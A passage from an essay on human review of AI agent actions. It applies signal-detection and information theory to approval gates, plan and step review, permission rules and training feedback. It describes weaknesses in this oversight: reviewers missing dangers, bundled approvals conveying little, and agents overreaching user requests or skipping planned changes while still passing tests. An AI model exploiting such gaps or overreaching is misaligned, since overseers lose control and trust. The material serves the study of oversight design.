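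Finer scales helped the people in the experiment, especially with the hardest patches, but the gain levelled off long before the roughly 500 levels the scale allowed. Most participants' confidence ratings also failed to reflect some of the evidence behind their choices. Researchers often measure this with meta-d′, which *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) defines as the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. If meta-d′ is lower than the actual d′, as it was for most of Dayan's cases, the ratings contain less information than they could.

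At a gate, Dayan's measure also shows how much the rating adds to the verdict. If the reviewer approved an action, they were right exactly when the action was safe. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognitive Efficiency*, which tests the measure on a face-matching task, gives a version calculated separately for each type of response. The average of that version over approvals and denials equals the extra information the rating gives about danger, which is about 0.006 bits per action in the example.

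Confidence can carry more information than the original choice if people learn something after choosing. Dayan simulates someone who picks the right answer 69% of the time. Their confidence supplies 0.10 bits about whether they were right when it draws on the original evidence and a weak new clue, and 0.62 bits when the new clue is strong. People in Fleck and Mitroff's picture searches may also have learned something after choosing, since they often corrected a miss just after pressing the key. A gate could therefore collect a confidence rating a few seconds after the verdict, before running the command.

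Confidence ratings won't expose a danger that has no visible signs. A reviewer may be very sure about `python3 setup.py` because it is familiar. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers who missed hidden defects were often highly confident. In such cases the ratings would direct the operator to the wrong requests.

### "Unsure" as a third answer

An "unsure" button lets the reviewer pass a request to someone with more time, evidence or expertise. In the example above, suppose the 2,195 unsure approvals go to a colleague who opens the scripts, denies 27 of the 30 dangerous actions and wrongly denies 5% of the safe ones. The overall hit rate rises from 60% to 87%, while the false-alarm rate rises only from 5% to about 6%.

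The improvement comes from the colleague's better evidence, and the "unsure" button only determines which cases the colleague reviews. If each second review costs $5, these reviews and the extra false alarms cost about $13,000. The reviews prevent $270,000 of damage if a miss costs $10,000, but only $2,700 if it costs $100. When misses cost that little, the reviewer should answer "unsure" much less often or not at all.

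Reviewers also differ in how readily they admit doubt. In the experiment that Dayan analyses, some participants reported low confidence and others high confidence almost regardless of the patch. An "unsure" button would therefore bring many requests from one reviewer and almost none from another, so an operator would need to check how informative each person's "unsure" is.

A medical alert gives some idea of how people use an option to postpone a decision. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* covers 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clinicians chose "remind me next visit" for 182 of them, about 15%, and chose it more than once for 18 of those. Postponing is a poor substitute for referral because the alert returns to the same clinician, who may know no more than before.

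Many of the refusals were postponements. Clinicians overrode 742 of the alerts, and in 650 of those cases they selected the reason that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Counting overrides alone would class all 650 as disagreement with the alert, although the clinicians were saying that they needed to know more. The figures don't show whether they followed up, or whether the postponed cases were the difficult ones.

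### Typing a number to approve a login

Some answers require the reviewer to supply information they can get only by looking in the right place. The most widely used example comes from multi-factor authentication (MFA), in which a person must enter a password and then confirm the login on their phone.

With a simple "approve" button, an attacker who has stolen the password can send request after request until the owner accepts one by accident or to make them stop. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes attackers generating hundreds of prompts in a short time. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reported that about 1% of Microsoft's users accept a simple approval request on the first try. If every later request had the same chance, 63% of users would accept at least one in a hundred requests, though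 people may become more suspicious or more worn down as the requests continue.

Number matching replaces the button with a two-digit code. The login screen displays the code, and the owner must type it into the phone. An owner who didn't start the login can't see the attacker's screen, so they don't know the code. *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023), from the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WA SOC), points out that each new request has its own code. Sending more requests therefore gains the attacker little.

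According to Weinert, number matching and additional context (the login's location and the application's name) "eliminated" these attacks in studies of live customer environments. He gave no counts and reported the two changes together, so we can't tell from his result how much each contributed. Microsoft was also promoting its own product. Still, a large effect is plausible because the attack depends on a reflexive tap, and number matching requires the user to enter a code.

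The typed digits prove only that the person can see the login screen or is in contact with someone who can, so the request may still be unsafe. Weinert notes that an attacker could give the owner the code through another channel, for example by phoning and pretending to be from the IT department.

The reviewer at an agent's approval gate is usually already at the screen where the request appeared. If the gate displayed a random code beside every command, the reviewer would type it as easily for a ruinous command as for a harmless one. Typing the code would show that someone was present and awake, which may be worth knowing, but it would add no information about the command. For that, the reviewer would have to type part of the evidence, such as the name of the database the agent is about to delete.

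### Prompts that require typing or swiping

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested this kind of prompt on people who thought they were reviewing online games. One game appeared to need Microsoft's Silverlight software, and an imitation Windows dialog asked whether to install it. The dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for half the participants and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for the other half. Each of the 2,277 participants saw one dialog.

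Most versions of the dialog drew attention to the publisher's name. In one, people had to retype the name before they could install. In another, they had to swipe the mouse across it. Others highlighted the name, delayed the install button or printed the name in yellow on black. The table gives the share of people who refused to install in six of the twelve versions, calculated from the study's counts.

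| Dialog | Refused the fake publisher | Refused the real publisher | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 37% | 0.07 |
| Yellow on black | 61% | 35% | 0.64 |
| Highlight and five-second delay | 69% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Swipe | 64% | 44% | 0.50 |
| Highlight and swipe | 68% | 33% | 0.93 |
| Retype the name | 68% | 40% | 0.70 |

People who saw the ordinary dialog could hardly tell the two publishers apart. The other versions clearly improved d′, mostly through better discrimination rather than a general reluctance to install. With about 90 people in each cell, each d′ is uncertain by about ±0.4, so the ranking among the improved versions is unreliable. Retyping the name took people the longest but worked no better than printing it in bright colours.

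Retyping did make people read the publisher's name. Of the 53 people who installed the fake software from the ordinary dialog, only 9 could pick out the name afterwards, compared with 23 of the 31 who installed it after retyping. But those 23 installed the software even though they had read "Miicr0s0ft" closely enough to remember it. In pilot tests, people who did this often said their antivirus software would protect them. So a reviewer who is forced to read evidence may still not understand it or care about it.

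A second experiment, with 573 people, shows that extra effort can be mistaken for better judgement. A game asked for permission either to store a website cookie or to access every file on the computer. Making people retype the permission raised refusals of the dangerous request from 49% to 93%, but it also raised refusals of the harmless one from 43% to 77%. With a ten-second delay instead, people refused 81% of the dangerous requests and 76% of the harmless ones, a d′ of about 0.2, no better than with the ordinary dialog. Most of them seem to have lost interest in the game while they waited.

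These participants were all seeing the new dialogs for the first time. In a third experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues had people dismiss the same dialog repeatedly for two and a half minutes, then changed one line of text to tell them to press "No". Only about 14% of those with the ordinary dialog obeyed the first time, and the bright colours barely helped. The rate was 58% for those who had to swipe across the line and 74% for those who had to retype it. So retyping works better than colour once people are habituated, even though the two performed alike at first.

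That experiment had no low-repetition group for comparison. *Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 replication by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added one. Without any aid, heavy repetition cut the share of people who responded to the changed line to a third. With the two designs that made people interact with the line, repetition did not reduce that share. The whole task lasted minutes, though, and noticing an instruction to press "No" is much easier than recognising a dangerous command.

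The delay also shrinks with practice. People took a median of 37 seconds to complete their first swipe and less than five once they had learned how. But even three or four extra seconds per prompt would add up for a developer who answers hundreds, which is a reason to use such prompts for only a few kinds of action.

Typed answers also suit only some kinds of danger. The experiments worked because one short line contained the clue, and the program could identify that line. An agent's gate could require the reviewer to type the name of the server that a command will erase. But typing out `python3 setup.py` would be wasted effort, because the danger is in the file's contents.

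### Writing down a reason

Asking for a written reason should make people think about why they are going ahead. The best evidence comes from *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker and colleagues, 2016), a randomized trial of 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. It measured antibiotic prescribing only for respiratory infections that antibiotics don't help, such as colds.

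For 18 months, each practice received none, some or all of three interventions. In the first, accountable justification, clinicians who ordered an antibiotic saw a box prompting them to type a reason, which appeared in the patient's record. If they left the box empty, a note that they had given no justification appeared there instead. In the second, clinicians saw suggestions for other treatments, and in the third, they received emails comparing their prescribing with that of the best performers.

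| Intervention | Prescribed antibiotics at the start | After 18 months | Extra fall compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points |

Justification and peer comparison had statistically significant effects, but suggested alternatives did not. The interval for the effect of justification runs from 2.9 to 9.1 points. Without the control group, the written justification would have appeared to cause the whole 18-point fall.

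In an earlier pilot, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, clinicians completed a training module before researchers randomly assigned them to combinations of the same three interventions. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, but none of the interventions was significantly associated with the fall. The pilot covered only about 3,000 visits a year, too few to rule out an effect of the size found in the main trial.

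The main trial shows that having clinicians write reasons can raise the hit rate, if prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic counts as a miss. The figures don't include patients who needed antibiotics, so they can't show whether clinicians judged better or became more reluctant to prescribe. The effort of typing a reason could by itself make them somewhat more reluctant.

Ordinary reason fields often collect very little useful information. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examines about 4.2 million overridden drug alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Clinicians gave no reason for 38% of them, so the field evidently wasn't always compulsory. They picked "physician approved override" for another 43%, which only repeats that the override happened. They typed something in 13,461 cases, and 68% of those entries were nonsense, such as "S", "CCCC"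 or "Gjgfh".

A more plausible reason can be just as uninformative. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care. Clinicians chose "will monitor as recommended" 44% of the time. They chose "other" 98 times but gave an explanation in only 18 of those cases. Reviewers judged 158 of the overrides inappropriate. That is more than the number that lacked a specific reason, so some of the inappropriate overrides must have come with a plausible reason from the menu.

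The antibiotic trial differed from these systems in ways that probably matter. Its prompt concerned one kind of decision, on which the medical guidelines were clear, and a colleague or patient might later read the answer. The Saudi clinicians faced millions of alerts and had little reason to expect that anyone would read what they typed. Nobody has separated these explanations by comparing public and private reasons for the same decisions. For now, requiring a reason on every agent prompt seems more likely to produce "ok" and "needed" than careful thought. Careful thought is more likely if the reviewer has to give a reason only for the occasional deletion of live data, and the reason is recorded where the reviewer's team will see it.

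### Editing, responding and taking over

Several agent platforms let the reviewer do more than accept or refuse a proposed action. LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, offers approve, edit and reject, and developers can choose which to allow for each tool. An edit changes the details of the tool call before it runs. For example, a reviewer who wants to delete old log files but keep last week's can change the dates in the command.

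A reviewer can also respond with a message, as when a Claude Code user selects "No" and types a comment. The message can ask a question, correct a misunderstanding or describe a safer method, and the agent then makes a new proposal. Amazon's Bedrock Agents also has an option called return of control, in which the agent sends the details of an action to the developer's application instead of running it. A person can then change the details or add information before the action runs.

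An answer richer than yes or no can contain far more than one bit. Choosing which of 20 files an agent may delete takes up to 20 bits, since each file is a separate yes or no. Most of this information describes what the reviewer wants rather than whether the original action was dangerous, and it can make the agent's work more useful without changing d′.

Richer answers can also raise the hit rate by making it cheaper to object. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 1.9, a prevalence of 0.1% and a cost of $10,000 per miss. If wrongly denying a safe action costs $20, a reviewer using the best criterion stops 72% of dangerous actions and 9% of safe ones. If a quick question or correction reduces that cost to $5, the best criterion falls by about 0.7, and the reviewer intervenes in 91% of dangerous actions and 28% of safe ones. This assumes that each intervention in a dangerous action removes the danger,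 and that people adjust their criterion as far as they should, which they usually don't.

Editing is harder than approving because the reviewer has to know what the right action is. It also creates a new action that nobody has reviewed. Someone who narrows a deletion command by hand can mistype the folder name, and if the gate runs the edited command immediately, they have no chance to catch the mistake. The program could reduce this risk by checking the edited command against its permission rules and showing its effects before running it.

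There is little public evidence on how well people use these options. The 2026 tests of human reviewers scored approvals and denials, not edits. Demand for edits may vary, judging from two medical studies. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians gave "will adjust dose as recommended" as the reason for 17% of their overrides, which amounts to approving the order with a change. In the blood pressure study, clinicians said they would order a different dose after only 11 of the 1,243 alerts. Neither figure measures whether the new dose was right.

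A fair test would give two groups of reviewers the same requests and judge the actions that ran. One group could only approve or deny, while the other could also edit. The usual four outcomes wouldn't be enough to score the test, because an edit can remove the danger and keep the useful part of an action, leave the danger in place, or break something that was safe. Counting edits as denials would give the reviewer credit for all three when the original action was dangerous.

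## Reviewing plans, pairs and steps instead of single actions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they review but only 3% of permission prompts. In plan mode, the agent reads the project and describes its proposed changes, then waits for approval before editing anything. Anthropic, which published both figures, takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

A verdict that goes against the agent 39% of the time can carry up to 0.96 bits of information, compared with 0.19 bits for one that does so 3% of the time. How much of that information is about danger depends on why people reject plans.

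### Why people reject so many plans

A plan contains more to object to than a single command. If a plan contained 16 separate decisions and a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each, the user would reject 39% of plans, even if they examined each decision no more closely than they would a permission prompt.

Plans may also be wrong more often because people ask for them when the work is hard. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *Waypoint*, interviewed ten software practitioners, who said they planned more for large features and unfamiliar systems. The interviews also suggest that plans may not get close attention. Six of the ten skimmed plans, limited their reading time or simply let plans through, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand.

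Some rejections are probably just a way to steer the agent. Felder and colleagues had 16 developers review plans from Claude Code or Codex and sorted the developers' requests by purpose. Of the 54 requests made in the agents' ordinary plan modes, only 7 corrected or added something the software had to do. Twelve concerned how the plan was presented, and 11 asked for clarification. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) similarly report that when the 12 people who tried that interface edited the agent's plan, they usually did so to add personal preferences.

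Anthropic hasn't published users' reasons for their decisions, how long they spent reviewing or how many of the rejected plans were flawed. Independent graders could judge a sample of rejected and approved plans. If plans are wrong more often than single actions, the graders should find serious faults in most of the rejected ones. If users reject plans to steer the work, most rejected plans should be sound, and the next version should differ mainly in matters of preference. To test attention, researchers could plant the same visible danger, such as deleting a live database, in both a plan and a permission prompt, then compare how often people catch it.

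### Choosing between two plans

An agent could also offer two plans and ask the reviewer to pick one, which psychologists call a forced choice. In the standard case, exactly one plan is dangerous, and the reviewer picks the one that seems less suspicious.

An unbiased reviewer who approves or denies single plans sets the criterion midway between the average suspicion levels for safe and dangerous plans, d′/2 from each. The reviewer is right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ again means the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point. A reviewer shown one safe plan and one dangerous plan can instead compare their levels of suspicion. The difference between those levels averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of the two add up. The reviewer is right whenever the dangerous plan looks worse, which has probability Φ(d′/√2). At a d′ of 1.5, comparing pairs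 instead of judging single plans raises accuracy from 77% to 86%.

The reviewer is equally perceptive in both cases, with a d′ of 1.5. The improvement comes from having two pieces of evidence and knowing that exactly one plan is dangerous. A choice between two plans gives about 0.40 bits, compared with 0.23 for a yes-or-no verdict when half the plans are dangerous. But the reviewer has to read twice as much, so the information per plan falls slightly, to 0.20 bits. The main advantage of a forced choice is that it needs no criterion, so even a reviewer who is reluctant to deny still indicates which plan seems more dangerous.

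The textbook case assumes that exactly one plan in each pair is dangerous, but in practice both are usually safe and sometimes both are dangerous. Suppose 1% of an agent's plans are dangerous and it carries out 10,000 tasks. Without review, it would run 100 dangerous plans. If it offered two plans for each task, and whether one was dangerous didn't depend on the other, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 would pick a dangerous plan about 30 times, without turning down any task. To let through as few dangerous plans, an approve-or-deny reviewer with the same d′ would have to reject about 17% of the safe ones.

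However, two plans from the same model are likely to reflect the same misunderstandings. If the second plan is dangerous in half the cases where the first is, the reviewer will pick a dangerous plan about 64 times. If the two are always dangerous together, the number returns to 100, because the reviewer never has a safe alternative to a dangerous plan. A "neither" button would let the reviewer refuse both, but the reviewer would then need a criterion again for when to refuse.

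People may also choose for reasons unrelated to danger. Felder and colleagues cite Balepur and colleagues, who found that people don't reliably prefer the plans that help them carry out a task. A reviewer who is asked which plan is better may pick the more polished one.

### What each kind of review can detect

| What the reviewer judges | What they can detect | What they can't detect |
|---|---|---|
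| The plan, before work starts | Misunderstood goals, missing tasks, risky methods | Departures from the plan |
| Each step, before it runs | Wrong details, such as the wrong account | Steps that the agent never proposes |
| The finished result | Visible errors and omissions | Harm in time to prevent it |

A plan can look sound but rest on an assumption nobody checked. One practitioner told Felder and colleagues about a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki.

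Agents also depart from plans. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out the accepted plans, then checked 51 requests that developers had added to those plans. The agents fulfilled 42 of them. One agent finished the server side of a feature but left out the planned web and mobile changes, and its work still passed all the researchers' tests of that feature.

Step review catches wrong details that a plan leaves out, and 31% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues review changes this way. But a reviewer who sees one step at a time can miss harm that several steps cause together, as in the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues. Some systems ask the user to watch the agent instead of answering prompts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent has a "watch mode" that requires active supervision on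 sensitive sites such as email. Users who supervise this way are prone to the vigilance decrement.

People often turn down finished work too. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), developers accepted 64% of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from Codex, 49% from Devin and 35% from GitHub's agent. These figures describe agents from 2025, and developers also decline changes that would do no harm, but the figures are consistent with the idea that people find more to object to in larger pieces of work. Reviewing a result works well for code that nobody has used yet, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

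Developers sometimes review less carefully at one stage because they rely on their review at another. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies four kinds of oversight: instructions given in advance, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards. Felder and colleagues report that some developers in that study spent less effort reviewing the code because they assumed the agent had followed the plan. One developer whom Felder and colleagues interviewed barely reviewed finished code for the same reason, while another spent less than five minutes on the plan and then read the code line by line. Relying mainly on the code review is safer if the agent's work is easy to undo.

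### Experiments with plans and steps

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested both kinds of advance review with 248 people. An agent built on GPT-3.5 handled six simulated errands, such as exchanging currency and planning a trip. Three of its initial plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check and correct each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

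The participants who couldn't edit plans said whether they trusted each one to produce a correct outcome. Going by the published averages, they distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of roughly zero. This may understate how well they judged outcomes, because a flawed plan could succeed and a correct one could fail. With no user involvement, the agent handled a credit card repayment correctly 78% of the time despite a flawed plan, but a trip to Japan only 6% of the time with a correct one.

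The table shows how often the agent completed the errands correctly.

| | Agent's own plan | Editable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic steps | 54% | 47% |
| Steps checked by the user | 53% | 56% |

The overall differences aren't statistically reliable, but individual errands show what each kind of review missed. The plan for the currency errand put two transactions into one step, and the agent could take only one action per step. None of the 64 people who could check steps but not edit the plan completed this errand, because no prompt appeared for the missing transaction. Among those who could edit the plan, 10% to 13% succeeded.

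For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that broke the user's instructions. Letting people check the steps raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. The plan for setting alarms was also correct, but when people could edit it and couldn't check the steps, the success rate fell from 95% to 75%.

He and colleagues conclude that involving users in the steps helped more consistently than involving them in the plan. But GPT-3.5 was far weaker than current agents, and the rule of one action per step produced a kind of flaw that few users would recognise. A newer agent might make fewer mistakes during the steps, in which case checking the plan would matter more.

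Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to make plans easier to review. It marks a plan's assumptions and the evidence for each, highlights unusual decisions and lets the developer comment on any part. Sixteen developers each used it for one feature and an ordinary plan mode for another. With Waypoint, they made 35 requests about the software's behaviour or how to verify it, compared with 13 in the ordinary mode. But reviewing and revising also took longer, an average of 18 minutes instead of 8, so the rate of these requests rose much less than their number, from about one every ten minutes to one every eight.

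Developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out a Waypoint plan, although they scored no better on a short comprehension quiz. The study can't show whether their greater confidence was justified, because all 32 implementations passed every test of the required features, as did 16 that agents produced without any plan. To test whether reviewers can tell dangerous plans from safe ones, a study would need to include some plans with known dangers.

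Mozannar and colleagues report a large benefit from involving a user, which they simulated with a language model. On 162 research questions, the agent Magentic-UI answered 30% correctly alone and 52% when the simulated user could comment on plans and help when the agent got stuck. The simulated user had access to a human-written solution for each question and supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks. The experiment measured how much a well-informed helper can add, but did not test whether people can spot a bad plan.

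### One verdict for many actions

Approving a plan can amount to approving every action in it, and an "always allow" rule approves actions that the agent hasn't proposed yet. One verdict carries at most one bit however many actions it covers, so a verdict on 100 actions averages at most 0.01 bits per action.

A real reviewer would convey much less. Suppose an agent bundles 20 actions into one request, and each has an independent 1% chance of being dangerous. The reviewer with a d′ of 1.9 reads all 20 and denies the bundle if any of them looks suspicious enough. With the criterion they used for single actions, they would deny 64% of harmless bundles, because each safe action has a 5% chance of looking that suspicious. To cut that 64% to 5%, they would need a much higher criterion, which would lower their chance of stopping a bundle with one dangerous action to about 22%. The table extends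 the calculation to 100 actions.

| Actions per verdict | Bits per verdict | Bits per action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 20 | 0.039 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.033 | 0.0003 |

Reviewing each of 10,000 actions separately stops 60 of the 100 dangerous ones and blocks 495 safe ones. Reviewing them in bundles of 20 stops about 25 dangerous actions and blocks about 810 safe ones. The reviewer reads the same amount either way, so the loss comes entirely from having to give one answer per bundle. Letting the reviewer reject individual actions within a bundle would avoid this loss.

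A single verdict works much better when the actions it covers are either all acceptable or all unacceptable. If `npm test` always runs the same harmless tests, one approval can be enough for a thousand runs. But a rule that allows every Python command covers a thousand different scripts, most of which don't exist when the user approves it. By the data-processing inequality, that approval can't convey anything about the scripts' contents beyond what the user could already predict. Even `npm test` is less predictable than it looks, because the agent may be able to edit the tests.

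People seem reluctant to settle such questions in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a group of 35 people set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. This group stopped 40% of the actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, compared with about 60% for the group that reviewed every action.

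Most of the shortfall came from the prompts rather than the "allow" rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. Participants with rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed everything. More cautious people may have chosen "never" and so seen fewer prompts, but this can't explain the whole gap, because even counting automatic blocks, the group with rules stopped 40% of overreaching actions, compared with 60% in the other group. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed from the start, since the study later recruited extra people only for the group with rules.

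The "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions, 20 of which were attempts to read private data. None of the user's requests required private data, so banning the agent from reading it blocked no useful work. But a ban on spending money would also have stopped the agent from booking the airport ride the user had asked for.

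## What an agent can learn from a verdict

Suppose an agent finishes a task in 20 steps, one of which is faulty, and a reviewer rejects the whole run. The agent now knows that something was wrong, but not which step caused it. Finding the faulty step takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits of information. If there are eight possible replacements for that step and only one is right, choosing it takes another 3 bits.

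A verdict supplies at most one bit, so the agent would need eight verdicts to find the right correction among 160 possibilities, even if each verdict ruled out half of those remaining. An agent that changes one step at a time and resubmits the run would need about 80 attempts on average, because each rejection rules out a single correction. The first of those verdicts supplies about 0.055 bits. If the reviewer named the faulty step, the average would fall to between four and five attempts.

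Reviewing actions one at a time gives the agent a better idea of where the fault is, but the denied action may not be where the agent went wrong. In the invoice example, a careful reviewer would refuse to let the agent send `report.csv`, although the agent made its mistake several steps earlier.

### How feedback enters training

A model can use a comment straight away by reading it and trying again. For the comment to affect later sessions, someone has to save it as an instruction or train the model on it, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

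Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train models with pass-or-fail scores. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. Training then makes everything in the above-average attempts more likely and everything in the below-average ones less likely. In the 20-step example, one rejected run counts against the 19 sound steps as much as against the faulty one. Distinguishing the sound steps from the faulty one takes many attempts, and it works because the sound steps also appear in runs that pass.

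*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) points out that learning stalls when every attempt in a group gets the same score. This would happen often with human approvals. If a reviewer had a 97% chance of approving each attempt, 78% of groups of eight would be all approvals, and the model would learn nothing from them.

Other kinds of feedback enter training differently:

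- **Good-or-bad labels.** Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) learns from single labelled answers, so it doesn't need several attempts at one task. It makes answers labelled good more likely than they were under the original model, and answers labelled bad less likely. Developers can give the two labels different weights, which matters when approvals outnumber denials by 32 to 1.
- **Preference pairs.** In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then train the first model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and directly makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.
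- **Step labels.** In process supervision, someone marks each step as right or wrong. If everyone already knows that exactly one of 20 steps is faulty, the 20 labels together carry 4.3 bits, not 20. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) notes that scoring steps this way requires training additional models.
- **Edits and written criticism.** An edit can serve as an example to imitate, or as a preference pair in which the edited version beats the original. Criticism takes more work to use. One approach has the model read the criticism and try again, then trains it to give the improved answer without having seen the criticism.

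### Feedback as a choice from a set

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to compare all of these. They treat any feedback as a choice from a set of options, and link each option to something the robot could do. The person is more likely to choose options that lead to behaviour they value. If r(c) is the value of the behaviour that option c stands for, then:

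P(choosing c) = exp(β r(c)) / sum of exp(β r) over all the options

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always pick the best. The robot uses this formula to infer from the choice what the person probably values.

An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information. The table applies this limit to the 20-step run.

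| Feedback | Options | What the choice implies | Most bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or deny | 2 | Going ahead is better than stopping, or the reverse | 1 |
| Preference pair | 2 | The chosen run is better than the other | 1 |
| Naming the faulty step | 20 | That step is worse than the others | 4.3 |
| Correcting the step | 160 | That correction is better than the others | 7.3 |
| Written criticism | Every message the reviewer might write | Runs that fit the message are better | No fixed limit |

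A preference pair, like a verdict, can convey at most one bit. It usually conveys closer to a full bit than a verdict does, because either run may well be preferred, whereas reviewers approve nearly every request.

Jeon and colleagues interpret switching a robot off as a preference for stopping over what the robot was about to do. They interpret punishment as a preference for whatever the person had expected instead, because studies found that people reward and punish robots relative to their expectations. A developer who presses "No" to deny an action could mean either. If the developer wanted the agent to stop, it should drop the action, but if they expected something different, it should look for a better way to do it.

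An agent can also learn from the kind of feedback a person chooses. If a reviewer could have typed a correction but pressed "No" instead, the agent might infer that no small correction would have helped. This inference would be risky at a real approval gate, since the reviewer may just have been busy.

An agent that misjudges how its reviewer behaves can become badly overconfident. Suppose it thinks a developer is equally likely to welcome or dislike changes to a shared settings file. A welcome change has a value of 1, an unwelcome one −1 and stopping 0, and β is 1. One approval raises the probability that such changes are welcome from 50% to 73%, and ten approvals raise it above 99.99%. But if there is an even chance that the developer approves everything unread, ten approvals should raise the probability only to 51%. A single denial would still be informative, because it could not come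 from a developer who approves everything.

The same mathematics can help an agent decide what feedback to ask for. In experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most informative when the robot knew little about what the person wanted, and comparisons became more useful later. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses their model to select informative combinations of feedback and environments.

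### Pass-or-fail scores against text

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on logic puzzles and mathematics. Qwen3-235B, a model about thirty times larger, criticised Llama's first attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems Llama solved on its first try after training, without criticism.

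| Training | Knights and Knaves | Binary Matrix | Shortest Path | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 0.1 | 3.4 | 37.6 |
| GRPO, one attempt | 37.3 | 12.5 | 38.5 | 52.6 |
| GRPO, second attempt after criticism | 35.2 | 95.0 | 38.4 | 52.3 |
| Imitating its own revised answers | 80.2 | 97.6 | 83.0 | 54.8 |
| Predicting the criticism | 88.0 | 97.8 | 90.5 | 56.7 |

Text feedback helped a lot with the puzzles but only slightly with the mathematics problems, which came from a different set than the training problems. Training the model with criticism and a second attempt barely improved its first attempts, except on Binary Matrix. The model learned to use criticism but needed extra training to do well without it.

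The larger model's criticism gave the small model knowledge as well as a more detailed verdict. Song and colleagues also replaced the criticism with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. The method that imitates revised answers then did worse on both tasks they tested, which shows that the content of the criticism mattered. The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from locating the mistake and how much from the larger model's skill at fixing it.

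Hübotter and colleagues trained a model without a tutor, using a method called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). SDPO shows the model its own attempt along with feedback, such as an error message. The model recalculates how likely each word should have been, and training moves its original probabilities towards the new ones. Training can therefore target the faulty line of a program and leave the rest alone.

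On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, from 27.9% to 48.8%. GRPO reached 41.2%, and SDPO matched that final score with a quarter as many attempts. Much of SDPO's improvement depended on correct solutions the model had found itself. After 60 training steps, accuracy was 39.9% when the feedback was only the program's output, 42.6% when it was only a correct solution from another of the model's attempts, and 48.3% with both.

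SDPO also scored somewhat higher than GRPO, 70.2% compared with 66.6%, on science and tool-use questions where the only outside feedback was pass or fail. It did this by treating successful attempts as feedback on failed ones. So part of its advantage came from making better use of the same verdicts, without a richer answer from the reviewer.

Later experiments have been less favourable. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, a reproduction from October 2026, found that SDPO and GRPO performed similarly on the five science and tool-use subjects they trained on. In four of the five cases, SDPO lowered accuracy on the other subjects, while GRPO preserved it. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that when answers had to be short, SDPO led GRPO early in training but scored lower on two mathematics competitions. In *Rebellious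 Student* (2026), SDPO's score fell to zero within 20 steps on a model not yet trained to follow instructions. One suspected cause is that SDPO suppresses words such as "wait", which models use when they stop to check their reasoning.

Text can also improve an agent without changing its weights. *GEPA* (2025) describes a program that writes comments on a model's attempts and revises the model's instructions. The program outperformed GRPO by 6% on average across six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. Feedback Descent, which also revises text instead of weights, beat GRPO on story writing but did no better than the untrained model on Song and colleagues' puzzles.

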